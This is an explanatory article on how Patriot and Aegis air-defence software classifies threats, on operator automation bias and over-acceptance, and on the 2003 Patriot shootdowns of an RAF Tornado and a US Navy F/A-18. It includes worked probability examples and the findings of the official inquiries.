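# Automated threat classification and operator over-acceptance in military systems

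## How weapons label a threat and when accepting the label is a mistake

Automated threat classification is the use of software to label the objects that a weapon system's sensors detect, for example as aircraft, ballistic missiles, or missiles homing on the radar itself. Air-defence forces have relied on it for decades because fast targets leave a crew little time to identify each radar echo by hand. Two American systems that use it are Patriot, a truck-mounted surface-to-air missile system that entered service with the US Army in 1984, and Aegis, the US Navy's shipborne counterpart. In both, software labels and ranks the objects on the radar, and human operators either approve each shot or supervise while the software fires.

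Crews have acted on wrong labels. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 after the system reported missiles that did not exist, killing three aircrew. Killing one's own or allied forces by mistake is called fratricide. A crew can weigh good evidence properly and still be unlucky, so a wrong shot does not by itself prove bad judgement. Over-acceptance means acting on a machine's threat label with more confidence than the evidence available to the operator warrants. Distinguishing it from bad luck requires knowing how the system produced the label and what else the operators could have checked in the time they had.

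### From detection to shot

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, up to eight launchers, a power plant, an antenna truck and a control van. The van is the only part with people in it during an engagement, according to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997). The Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) describes an officer and an enlisted operator sitting at two display consoles in the van. The weapons control computer is beside them.

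When the radar picks up an object, the computer opens a track, a running record of the object's position, speed and height under an assigned number. The track then needs a classification (what the object is) and an identification (whose it is). Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, an account by an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, places both in the first of four stages (observe, orient, decide, act). The radar detects and classifies the object, and the humans add outside information, such as knowing that friendly aircraft are due home. In the second stage, the crew asks whether the object is hostile and whether it is a valid target under the rules of engagement, the orders stating when a unit may fire.

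The computer classifies tracks by rule. A hypothetical rule might label a track as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions and so threatens the battery itself, if it flies faster than a set speed, is within a set band of heights, descends towards the radar more steeply than a set angle, and doesn't respond to a radio query. A friendly jet with a dead radio could meet all four conditions while descending fast towards an airfield behind the battery. The computer would then label it a missile, because the rule doesn't take the airfield into account.

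Looser limits in such tests let fewer missiles through but misclassify more aircraft as missiles. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the limits in Patriot's computer in 2003 were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. Hawley calls Patriot's engagement logic "brittle", meaning that it handles unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. Operators then have to resolve the ambiguity, if they have the time and expertise.

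The radio query in the invented rule is identification friend or foe, or IFF. An interrogator on the ground or in the air sends a coded signal, and equipment in a friendly aircraft automatically answers with its own code. IFF has five modes, which can work alone or in parallel; Mode 1 is unencrypted and Mode 4 is encrypted. A correct encrypted answer is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of an answer is much weaker evidence that it isn't. A missile gives no answer, but neither does a friendly aircraft if its equipment has failed or the interrogator lacks the right codes. The pilot may not know that the equipment has failed, because the Ministry of Defence found that certain power failures in the Tornado's IFF might produce no warning in the cockpit.

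*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes a 1991 US Navy training manual on how to treat a contact that does not respond to identification friend or foe (IFF) signals. The manual warns that the IFF equipment may well be faulty and advises sending aircraft to investigate. If time is short, however, the crew must assume that the contact is an enemy, even though the evidence is the same.

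The 1987 Patriot manual lists six identification labels: friend, true friend, assumed friend, special friend, unknown and hostile. Whether a battery may fire at an "unknown" depends on a separate setting, the weapon control status. Under "weapons free" a battery may fire at anything it has not positively identified as a friend, and under "weapons tight" only at targets it has identified as hostile. "Weapons hold" forbids firing except on a formal order or in self-defence. Because of the self-defence exception, the crew has grounds to fire even under this most restrictive status if the computer labels a track as a missile coming at the battery.

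The computer next evaluates which tracks are hostile and threatening, ranks them in the order the battery should engage them, and displays the result on the operators' screens. At battalion level, a second control van compares identity reports from several batteries, neighbouring battalions and higher headquarters, and resolves conflicts among them. A battery cut off from the battalion has to rely on its own radar.

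If the decision is to fire, the computer sends a launch command to a chosen launcher by fibre-optic cable or radio, according to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*. The radar picks up the departing missile and steers it towards the target. In the final phase, the missile receives radar energy reflected from the target and sends its measurements to the ground, where the computer calculates corrections.

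The crew can question or interrupt this sequence. For any track, an operator can send a fresh IFF query, call up the data file, display the flight path history or change the identity label by hand. Three other controls block or stop an engagement. "Engage hold" blocks automatic launches against the target, "cease fire" stops the engagement but lets any missile already in the air fly on, and "hold fire" stops the engagement and destroys that missile. An operator can therefore miss contrary evidence that one button press would display, either because there is no time to look or because the label seems to have settled the target's identity.

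### Semi-automatic and automatic modes

Patriot has separate mode settings for identification and engagement. In semi-automatic engagement mode, the system recommends a shot and a human must authorise it. In automatic mode, it fires unless a human stops it. Aegis divides the work similarly through "doctrines", sets of preset conditions that the crew switches on. The comparison below follows Kahn and colleagues.

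| Task | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| A human identifies the track | Manual identification, from location, speed, IFF and electronic emissions | Manual identification, from the same evidence |
| The computer identifies the track | Automatic identification mode | Identification doctrine; an IFF doctrine also sends queries automatically within a chosen area, and a drop-track doctrine clears false tracks such as weather |
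| The computer picks out threats, a human fires | Semi-automatic engagement mode | Auto SM doctrine |
| The computer fires unless a human halts it | Automatic engagement mode | Auto-Special doctrine |

The two systems are nearly the same on paper, but an Aegis crew can switch on the doctrines for querying, identifying and dropping tracks one at a time or together. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic engagement mode as mostly all-or-none, with few points where operators can influence the engagement logic while it runs. Patriot's designers adapted that logic from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-ballistic missile system built to meet a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where there was little risk of hitting friendly aircraft. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace. But the Army could not simply give up the automatic mode, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast, and engagements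 with them are too complex, for a human to take part in each step.

Engineers often place such arrangements on a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan, a specialist in human control of machines, helped to establish. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, adapt it from Sheridan's 1992 book. In slightly simplified wording:

1. The computer offers no help, and the human does everything.
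2. The computer offers a complete set of possible actions.
3. It narrows the set to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the human approves.
6. It allows the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then necessarily informs the human.
8. It acts, and informs the human only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if its own program calls for that.
10. It does everything and ignores the human.

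Semi-automatic engagement sits at about level 5 and automatic engagement at level 6. If a distracted or undecided operator does nothing, the weapon holds fire at level 5 but fires at level 6.

A single number for a whole weapon can mislead, though, because identification and engagement can be automated to different levels. A crew may approve every launch by hand while the computer assigns every identity. The approval is then a level 5 decision based on a label that no human helped assign, and how useful it is as a check depends on whether the crew examines the label or merely confirms it.

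In either mode, operators do far less by hand than earlier air-defence crews did. Their work is supervisory control, which means monitoring an automated process and intervening when needed. Hawley and colleagues describe the move from semi-automatic to automatic mode as trading control, because the human hands a task over to the computer. In shared control, each handles a different part of the task at the same time. Much of the human contribution comes before any target appears, when the crew loads the battery's location, the masked terrain, the priorities and the engagement rules. During the battle, the crew's remaining job is to watch for the occasional case that the rules handle badly. Hawley and colleagues cite vigilance studies in which even motivated people struggled to watch a nearly inactive display for more than about half an hour. Hawley later concluded that an automated system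 with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, whichever mode is selected.

### Automation bias, weak and strong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue despite contrary evidence, or without looking for any. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) starts from a 1998 study of airline pilots by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which traced two kinds of error to the habit of using automated cues in place of vigilant checking. A commission error is acting on a wrong cue, as when a crew fires at an airliner because the screen shows a missile. An omission error is failing to act because no cue came, as when a crew ignores a missile that the software has not flagged.

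Automation bias is closely related to complacency, the term psychologists use for a decline in monitoring. People detect fewer malfunctions when automation runs a task than when they run it by hand. Automation bias concerns the decision that follows. The two often occur together because an operator who has stopped watching the machine is more likely to accept a bad cue.

Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only if evidence against the automated cue was accessible. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction shows the bias if the flight instruments visibly disagree, but not if nothing contradicts the instruction. They call evidence accessible if a person with the expertise appropriate to the role could, with suitable effort, recognise it as contradictory. Information that exists in the system but is out of practical reach because of bad design or excessive workload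 does not count.

This condition matters a good deal in air defence, where a crew with several urgent tracks may have no real chance to call up a flight path's history and think about it, even if it is one button away. Firing on a wrong label therefore does not by itself show automation bias. Over-acceptance is a broader category because it can occur without a contradictory instrument. An operator who treats a label as nearly certain when such labels are usually wrong has accepted too much, even if every display in the van agrees. If nobody has told the operator how often the labels are wrong, more of the responsibility falls on those who trained the crew and set its procedures.

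Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which the operator never consults the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the operator has seen it and follows the machine anyway. They regard weak bias as a kind of negligence that overlaps with complacency, and strong bias as deference, in which the operator treats the machine's judgement as more credible than their own because it comes from the machine.

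The distinction draws on two explanations in the psychological literature. The first is saved mental effort. People try to limit how much thinking they do, and accepting an automated cue takes less effort than searching for the answer. The second is excess trust, which means relying on a system more than its performance justifies, because of its reputation or a run of good experience with it. Saved effort explains well why an operator fails to look, but excess trust better explains why someone who has looked and seen a discrepancy still goes along with the machine. Linda Skitka and colleagues, whose work Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, held that belief in the computer's superiority matters most when all the data are easy to see, and that attention and effort matter more as the data become harder to obtain.

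A sceptic may doubt that strong bias exists. If an operator sees evidence against the label but is unsure how to read it, and knows that the machine has usually been right, following the machine may be rational. Strong bias would then be limited to people who follow the machine even though they are confident it is wrong, and there may be very few of them.

Jovchevski and colleagues reply first that trust is well calibrated when it matches the system's real capabilities, regardless of the operator's self-confidence. Their second reply imagines a loan officer who tentatively judges an applicant creditworthy, though the scoring software rates the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the software's data contain too few people with irregular incomes, like this applicant, but defers to it because it has generally performed well. The second reply is stronger because it identifies a reason,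 available at the time, for trusting the software less in this case. The first relies on outcomes to show whether trust was excessive, which would take a long series of them rather than a single bad one, because even well-placed trust sometimes fails. The dispute still lacks a measure of how much trust a given label deserves, which takes some arithmetic to work out.

### How much a "missile" label is worth

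All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 1 track in 1,000 is a missile and the rest are friendly aircraft. The classifier correctly labels 99% of missiles and wrongly labels 1% of aircraft as missiles. Suppose too that every missile is silent when queried by IFF, as are 5% of friendly aircraft, because of faults. In 100,000 tracks the numbers come out like this:

| | Missiles | Friendly aircraft |
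|---|---|---|
| All tracks | 100 | 99,900 |
| Label says "missile" | 99 | 999 |
| Label says "missile" and IFF is silent | 99 | about 50 |

The missile label alone is correct in 99 of 1,098 cases, or about 9%. This surprises people who hear that the classifier is "99% accurate", but aircraft outnumber missiles so heavily that a small error rate among them produces ten false labels for every true one. Ruling out contacts that reply to an IFF query removes 95% of the mislabelled aircraft and none of the missiles, which leaves 99 true labels out of about 149, or 66%.

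That improvement assumes that mislabelled aircraft are no more likely to be silent than any others. The assumption fails if the classifier has already used the missing reply. In the extreme case, the classifier labels only silent tracks as missiles, with the same overall error rates. All 999 mislabelled aircraft are then silent. An operator who becomes more confident in the label after seeing no IFF reply has counted the same fact twice, and the label is still right only 9% of the time. A new query would add information only if the earlier silence had been momentary.

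The Ministry of Defence lists the lack of an IFF response among the characteristics Patriot used to identify hostile missiles. A crew that sees "anti-radiation missile" and then "no reply" may therefore have less evidence than it appears to, because the label may already rest partly or entirely on the missing reply. Operators could tell only if the display showed which observations went into the label.

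The answer also depends on how common missiles are. If 1 track in 100 is a missile and nothing else changes, the label alone is right half the time, and a label plus independent silence is right about 95% of the time. A crew's belief about the threat it faces therefore matters as much as the classifier. That belief should be based on intelligence about the enemy and the volume of friendly traffic, but it can easily come from a tense briefing instead.

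Knowing the probability does not yet settle whether to fire. Write p for the probability that the track is a missile, C_F for the cost of shooting a friend and C_M for the cost of sparing a missile. Firing goes wrong when the track is a friend, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_F. Holding goes wrong when the track is a missile, so its expected cost is p × C_M. Firing is the better choice when the first figure is smaller than the second, which happens when

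p > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

If shooting a friend and sparing a missile are equally bad, the crew should fire when the probability that the target is a missile is above 50%, so a crew at 66% should fire. If shooting a friend is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 75%, and the same crew should hold fire on the same evidence. At 9%, the crew should hold fire in both cases. Firing would be justified only if sparing a missile were about ten times as bad as killing a friend. An anti-radiation missile pushes the crew toward treating a spared missile as the worse mistake, because it would harm people in or near the battery.

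The formula rests on the assumptions that the choice is final, that a shot always stops the missile, and that an unopposed missile always does its damage. Often the crew can also wait and check. Suppose the operator at 66% looks at the flight path, and that (again with invented figures) 90% of missiles and 10% of aircraft have a path like a missile's. A missile-like path raises the probability of a missile to about 95%, and any other path lowers it to about 18%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the crew would now fire in the first case and hold in the second, and its chance of a mistake would fall from about 34% to 10%. A crew with time for that check should do it before firing, even though 66% is well above its threshold. If the missile would arrive before the check was done, firing at once is the right decision, although about one time in three it will kill a friendly crew.

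## The RAF Tornado shot down by a Patriot battery, 22 March 2003

An American Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado, serial number ZG710, over Kuwait at 23:48 GMT on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq. The aircraft was returning from a mission over Iraq. It was 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait, so some accounts give the later date. An RAF Board of Inquiry examined the wreckage, the flight recorder and witness statements from both countries, while the US Army ran its own investigation. The Ministry of Defence published a summary of the Board's findings in May 2004, and later accounts rely heavily on it.

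### The engagement

ZG710 was the second of a pair of Tornados in a larger group of coalition aircraft. Its ground crew had tested the IFF equipment before engine start and found it working. When the aircraft re-entered Kuwaiti airspace, the aircrew ran their checks and noted that the IFF switches were in the right positions. The pilot then began his descent towards Ali Al Salem air base. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) describes the descent as a combat landing, in which the pilot stays high until close to the base and then dives towards the runway.

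The Patriot battery was stationed near Camp Doha, an American base in Kuwait, to protect ground troops from missiles. Its crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile appeared, coming directly at them. They queried the track by IFF and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for a missile, and they launched in self-defence. According to the Ministry of Defence, they had about one minute to decide. The Patriot missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams instantly, before either had begun to eject.

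### How a descending Tornado came to match a missile

Tony Mason, a retired air vice-marshal who was advising a parliamentary inquiry, told CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* (2004) that planes and missiles are so different that it was difficult to imagine a system confusing them. The Board listed eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side, and the first was the breadth of the classification criteria. The criteria were wide enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and they also covered a Tornado starting its descent. The Board thought they should have been "much tauter", based on what Iraq was known to have.

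The battery could have tightened its limits without new software. McCarthy notes that battalion headquarters could have passed narrower limits to the battery by voice, and that the crew could have typed them in by hand. Headquarters sent no such instruction. He also warns that a battery with very narrow limits might miss a real missile.

The battery also lacked its communications suite, which was still on its way from the United States, so it reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. It therefore had no data link to give it the wider picture of the airspace. The Board believed that the lack of communications equipment might also explain why nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes, the unencrypted IFF codes that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. This left encrypted Mode 4 as the battery's only means of recognising a friendly aircraft. Its Mode 4 interrogator worked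 throughout the engagement.

The Board found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any IFF query during the mission. It ruled out external damage and concluded that the navigator had not switched the equipment off. The remaining explanation was a fault, most likely in the power supply, that might give no warning in the cockpit. There were procedures for flying home without IFF, but a crew could follow them only if they knew it had failed. The Board also judged the written instructions on the subject misleading. An RAF unit equipped with Rapier, a short-range air-defence missile, regularly queried departing aircraft and logged no fault that day. McCarthy suggests that the unit may not have queried ZG710, may have missed its failure to reply, or may have had faulty equipment itself.

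The remaining factors were planning, rules of engagement and training. ZG710 flew at the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem, but planners had set these without allowing for the positions of the Patriot batteries or the range of their missiles. The rules of engagement let a crew fire on an anti-radiation missile in self-defence, and the Board found them too weak to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified. Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training dealt with generic threats and covered little about Iraq's weapons or how to recognise false alarms.

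Flight International (2004) calls the operators "newly trained" and the Board calls them fully trained, which can both be correct. In *Army of None* (2018), former Pentagon official Paul Scharre describes the officer who made the decision as a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training.

### What the crew could have known

A good deal of evidence pointed to a friendly aircraft, but very little of it was in the control van.

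| Evidence against the missile label | Where it was | Could the crew use it in about a minute? |
|---|---|---|
| The flight path so far | On the battery's own display | Yes, but it fitted the missile criteria |
| The next part of the flight path | Still to come | Only by holding fire |
| A Mode 1 reply | In the aircraft, if the fault had spared that mode | No, because the battery lacked the codes |
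| News of friendly aircraft returning to base | Air command and battalion headquarters | Only through a slow voice relay |
| The published descent procedure for Ali Al Salem | Airspace planners and RAF crews | Only if someone had briefed them beforehand |
| A narrower description of Iraq's missiles | Intelligence and higher headquarters | Only if someone had passed it on beforehand |
| The fault in the Tornado's IFF | Nobody had detected it | No |

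The Board thought a better picture of the airspace would probably have led the crew to identify ZG710 as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. McCarthy thinks the voice relay was no substitute, because its delays left too little time to ask battalion headquarters about an apparent incoming missile. These judgements are compatible, because a data link would have shown the crew friendly tracks before the alarm, whereas with the relay they had to ask for them during it.

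Another clue was that, according to CBS News, no Iraqi aircraft were flying that day. Anti-radiation missiles are usually launched from aircraft, so an officer who could see the whole airspace would have had reason to ask where this one had come from. A crew cut off from the air picture could not rule out an Iraqi aircraft that its own radar had missed. The Board's summary does not record whether the leading Tornado appeared on the battery's screen as a friend. If it did, the crew could have seen the supposed missile following a friendly aircraft home, which would have been a reason to doubt the classification.

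Waiting was the only check the crew could make without help. The Board concluded that if they had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified ZG710 as its flight path changed. This is the most important finding about the crew's decision, but also one of the least precise, because the Board did not say how long the crew would have had to wait. Holding fire was clearly the better choice if a few seconds would have been enough, but the crew could not have waited if a real missile would have hit the battery before the label changed. The Board treated the failure to wait as a problem of firing doctrine and training, not misconduct, which is fair because the crew had been taught to engage early.

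### The IFF query was not a second check

The aircraft's failure to answer the crew's IFF query gave them no new reason to believe it was a missile. The computer had already labelled the track a missile partly because there was no IFF reply, and according to the Ministry of Defence summary, a Mode 4 reply would have prevented that classification altogether. The crew's query relied on the same IFF equipment, which was not working. To the crew, however, the label and the unanswered query would have seemed like two separate pieces of evidence for firing.

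Having the Mode 1 codes might not have prevented the shootdown. The Board held that their absence made the accident more likely, and McCarthy calls them a double-check on Mode 4. That is correct if the fault affected only Mode 4. If a power failure had disabled the whole IFF set, a Mode 1 query would also have gone unanswered, and the Patriot crew might have taken this as further evidence that the aircraft was a missile.

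The failures that led to the accident were not independent in the sense that matters for judging how rare such an accident should be. In a well-known reading of it, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the think tank CNAS, Scharre writes that "three separate, independent systems failed": the automated identification, the IFF and the human operator. He adds that the failure of any one or two of them would have been manageable. He is right in one sense, since a working transponder, tighter criteria or a more patient crew would each have saved the aircraft.

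Suppose, with invented figures, that an aircraft's IFF transponder fails on one flight in 100, and that one flight in 100 descends like a missile within a battery's view. If the two are unrelated, both happen on one flight in 10,000. An operator with a separate source of information who caught 99 of every 100 false labels would miss one per million flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, so the chance of even one shootdown would be about 4%. An operator who checked the label only by querying the same broken transponder would catch no false labels, and about four shootdowns would be expected.

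The lack of an IFF reply was also weaker evidence than the crew's training suggested. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that IFF had "performed very poorly" and had also done so in many training exercises. CNAS quotes the task force as puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem.

Scharre attributes the operator's decision to automation bias. That term fits poorly under the definition Jovchevski and colleagues use, which requires contrary evidence within the operator's reach, and this crew had almost none on the screen. Over-acceptance describes the case better. The crew accepted a broad computer rule as enough to identify a track, with no other source of identification, in airspace that friendly aircraft were using. Much of their confidence in the rule came from their training.

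### A minute or ten seconds, by hand or automatically

Accounts of the engagement disagree about how much time the crew had to respond and whether they fired the missile or failed to stop it from launching. The crew made a commission error if they authorised the launch, but if the battery fired by itself, their mistake was failing to intervene.

Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise automation, wrote in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004) that Patriot operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. CBS News reported that they had "just seconds" to override the machine. The Board's figure of about a minute is better for the Tornado, because the Board was reconstructing this engagement and had the witness statements. CBS was describing what happens when the symbol for a ballistic missile appears. Cummings was commenting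 on the 2003 shootdowns together, and her figure may be right for an automatic engagement but not for ZG710.

Sources disagree about which engagement mode the battery was in. According to CNAS, it was in a semi-autonomous mode that required human approval for each shot, and the operator gave it. The defence news site Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time. Hawley does not say which mode this battery was in when it fired, but he traces both of the 2003 losses to the Army's habit of switching Patriot to automatic. He says that after the Tornado was lost, commanders put launchers on standby so that the system could "remain" in that mode.

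Some of the confusion comes from the word "autonomous", which the Board used for a battery operating without its normal links to headquarters. Flight International followed the Board closely and wrote that the system was in "autonomous mode" because its communications suite had not arrived. A reader could easily take that phrase to mean that the battery fired automatically. *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, an article from the Washington research institute Brookings, shows how the two meanings can be confused. It first describes soldiers firing on the computer's recommendation, and later refers to an automated system shooting down the jet.

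Both camps could be partly right if the battery had different settings for different threats. Hawley says the batteries in the second shootdown were in automatic mode for tactical ballistic missiles in particular. A later Army manual, which Brookings quotes, restricts engagements of aircraft to manual mode but lets the operator choose the mode for ballistic and anti-radiation missiles. The battery near Camp Doha could similarly have been set to fire automatically at ballistic missiles while its crew approved a shot at an anti-radiation missile by hand. This is conjecture, and the same manual is weak evidence against it, because it says crews typically engage anti-radiation missiles automatically too.

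A human launch is more likely than an automatic one. The Board wrote that the crew launched the missile and had a minute to decide whether to engage, which describes authorising a shot more naturally than failing to veto one. A human launch also fits the crew roles described in course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), in which a tactical control officer identifies the track and decides whether to engage, and an assistant fires the missile. However, the Board never named the mode, so the question remains open. The result would have been the same in either mode if the operator believed the label.

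### No negligence, and flaws at every level of command

The American and British governments both published their conclusions on 14 May 2004. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the region, found that the Patriot crew had fired in perceived self-defence. Central Command also found that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement and had not been negligent. Nobody faced charges or discipline. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's transponder, which answers IFF queries.

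Ivor Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. He named the transponder fault, the wide criteria in the Patriot computer, and rules of engagement that were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft without working IFF. The two governments agreed that the Patriot crew had obeyed their rules but disagreed about whether the rules were adequate. The British account is more convincing, because a broken transponder is an ordinary event for which the coalition already had procedures, and it became fatal only because the battery's criteria and orders relied so heavily on an IFF reply.

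McCarthy examines the question further up the chain of command in his MIT thesis, written under the engineer Nancy Leveson. Her method treats an accident as a failure of control rather than a series of component failures. The analyst identifies what each level, from the weapon crew to the theatre headquarters, was supposed to prevent, then asks what the people there believed and why their actions made sense to them. Accidents tend to happen when someone in control has an outdated understanding of the situation.

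Several groups relied on a radio reply from the Tornado's IFF that nobody confirmed after takeoff. The aircrew and their air wing mistakenly thought the IFF was working. Mode 4 had passed its test on the ground, and the wing expected the cockpit to show any later fault. The battery crew mistakenly thought Mode 4 was enough to identify friendly aircraft, and battalion headquarters may have thought so too when it let the battery operate without a data link.

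The battery was deliberately allowed to operate in this state because the equipment was late and the troops at Camp Doha needed protection from missiles. McCarthy could not establish whether battalion headquarters had considered the danger to friendly aircraft. The air and land commands had liaison officers with each other, but the approach procedures still did not allow for the battery. The combined headquarters above them could have required safe-passage corridors and more thorough IFF checks, and McCarthy considered its policies on both inadequate.

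The thesis contains little new evidence. McCarthy worked mainly from the Ministry of Defence summary and the Defense Science Board's report, and had to infer some of the beliefs he describes. His analysis is useful mainly because it shows that a different crew in the same van would have faced the same gaps. Most of his recommendations are therefore for people outside the crew. He wants controllers to challenge an aircraft's IFF at each handover during a flight and to tell its crew if there is no valid reply. He also wants someone other than the loading team to verify the codes, and the Army to reconsider whether batteries should operate while cut off in areas where friendly aircraft greatly outnumber threats. The head of RAF Strike Command had already called for an IFF check with a controller after every take-off, and for a cockpit warning in all failure modes.

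McCarthy's advice for the battery crews is harder to carry out. He recommends training them to identify targets independently of the computer and to override it when it is wrong. But by his own account, the crew near Camp Doha had no outside source of identification. To judge independently, they would have had to watch the flight path for longer, at the risk of letting a real missile get closer. This training would help only if the firing doctrine also allowed crews to hold fire while they watched.

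## The Navy F/A-18 shot down by Patriot missiles, 2 April 2003

Eleven days after the Tornado was lost, two Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18C Hornet near Karbala, in central Iraq, and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. White, who was 30, was flying back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk with one other Hornet shortly after midnight. The Patriot batteries were protecting the 3rd Infantry Division as it drove north towards Baghdad. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, White radioed that he had seen two launches, which appeared as white flashes in his night-vision equipment. He tried to evade the missiles, but they hit his aircraft in less than ten seconds.

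US Central Command published a summary of its investigation on 10 December 2004. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that one battery mistook the Hornet for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command centre, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front also detected a missile, and its crew concluded that they and the troops they were defending were the target. The command centre then gave an order, and two interceptors left that battery's launchers. The summary does not explain how a jet looked like a much faster missile.

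### How a missile track can appear without a missile

Hawley writes that the system reported a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The Army similarly blamed an "electromagnetic anomaly", according to a federal judge's ruling (Stearns, 2008, *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*). The command in charge of Patriot during the war said only that the mass of electronic signals on the battlefield, which it called "cluttered cyberspace", could have contributed to the shootdown (Arms Control Association, *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*). None of these accounts explains how stray signals produce a false missile track.

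In April 2004, Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and long-standing critic of Patriot, proposed a mechanism in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*. He considers two similar radars in the same operating mode that track the same aircraft. A radar finds an object's distance by timing the echo of its pulse. If one radar picks up the other's pulse reflected off the aircraft and treats it as its own echo, it calculates the wrong distance.

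Let R₁ be the distance from the aircraft to the radar that is misled, and R₂ its distance to the neighbour, which sends its pulse a time dt later. The stray pulse travels R₂ to the aircraft and R₁ onward. The misled radar has been timing since its own earlier pulse, so it calculates a round trip of R₁ + R₂ + c dt, where c is the speed of light. The correct figure is 2R₁. Writing dR for R₂ − R₁, the excess is

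dL = c dt + dR,

and the false target appears dL/2 farther away than the aircraft. As an invented example, a delay of 100 microseconds adds 30 kilometres to the path, and a neighbour 10 kilometres farther from the aircraft adds another 10, so the ghost appears 20 kilometres behind the aircraft. If the delay also grows by about 7 microseconds every second, the ghost recedes from the aircraft at roughly a kilometre per second. If the delay shrinks at that rate, the ghost approaches as fast as a short-range ballistic missile.

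Postol's mechanism, a displaced echo of a real aircraft, would partly reconcile two accounts of the engagement. Central Command wrote that the crews mistook White's aircraft for a missile, whereas Hawley says that there was nothing where the track was and that the Hornet was simply in the wrong place. The echo would lie in the same direction from the radar as the aircraft, which might explain why an interceptor sent toward the false track passed close enough to the jet to detect it.

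Still, the mechanism is a guess, as Postol acknowledges in his title. Nobody could test it against a recording of this engagement because none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working, according to *Blue On Blue* (2004) by Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who was embedded with the battalion before and during the invasion. Interference from friendly equipment did have a precedent. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* says that Patriots fired at phantom targets during the 1991 Gulf War, and that an Army official later admitted that electronic noise from American systems had played a part.

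### Why agreement between two batteries proved little

According to Central Command's summary, the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". Riggs, whose account comes from unnamed sources, identifies the battery that fired as Echo Battery. Its screen showed a missile that several batteries were tracking, with a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on Echo's position. The command centre confirmed the track.

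Much of this was the same evidence in different forms. The centre compared reports from the batteries, so its confirmation added little to what they had sent. A computer works out launch and impact points by extending the track backwards and forwards, so even a false track can produce both. The remaining evidence was the reports from two radars, and its value depends on whether both were likely to be wrong at the same time.

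Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 suspicious track in 100 is a real missile, and that each battery reports every real missile but also wrongly reports 5% of the other tracks. A second battery's report is strong evidence if the batteries' errors are unrelated, but it adds very little if they share a fault that makes one battery repeat its neighbour's false report four times out of five.

| Reports of a missile | Chance it is real if errors are unrelated | Chance it is real if the batteries share a fault |
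|---|---|---|
| One battery | 17% | 17% |
| Two batteries | 80% | 20% |

The crews could not tell from their screens which column applied. Both batteries used the same type of radar and software in the same electronic clutter. If Postol is right, the neighbouring radar may have helped produce the false missile track that it seemed to confirm.

However, his mechanism does not fully explain the agreement. By the same calculation, the neighbouring radar would have an error of equal size in the opposite direction, so two ghosts produced by one exchange of pulses would not normally appear in the same place. Something would have had to merge them into one track. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) may be relevant here, as it lists better "correlation of airborne objects" among the system's later software improvements. Correlation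 is the step that determines whether reports from different sensors refer to the same object.

A sensor with different weaknesses would have provided a better check. One such sensor, the large radar on an AWACS surveillance aircraft, was correctly tracking White's Hornet as friendly, according to a Navy commander's letter of August 2003. Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, cited the letter in the lawsuit before Stearns. The commander also wrote that the military had not integrated Patriot with the rest of the air-defence system, so the AWACS track did not settle the aircraft's identity for the people deciding whether to fire.

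Launch warnings from outside the battalion were another possible check, though a weaker one. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an internal information paper, lists a failure to receive early warning of ballistic missiles over the data networks. It also says that Patriot would probably be the only system to detect short-range missiles. A crew therefore could not rule out a missile just because it had received no outside warning.

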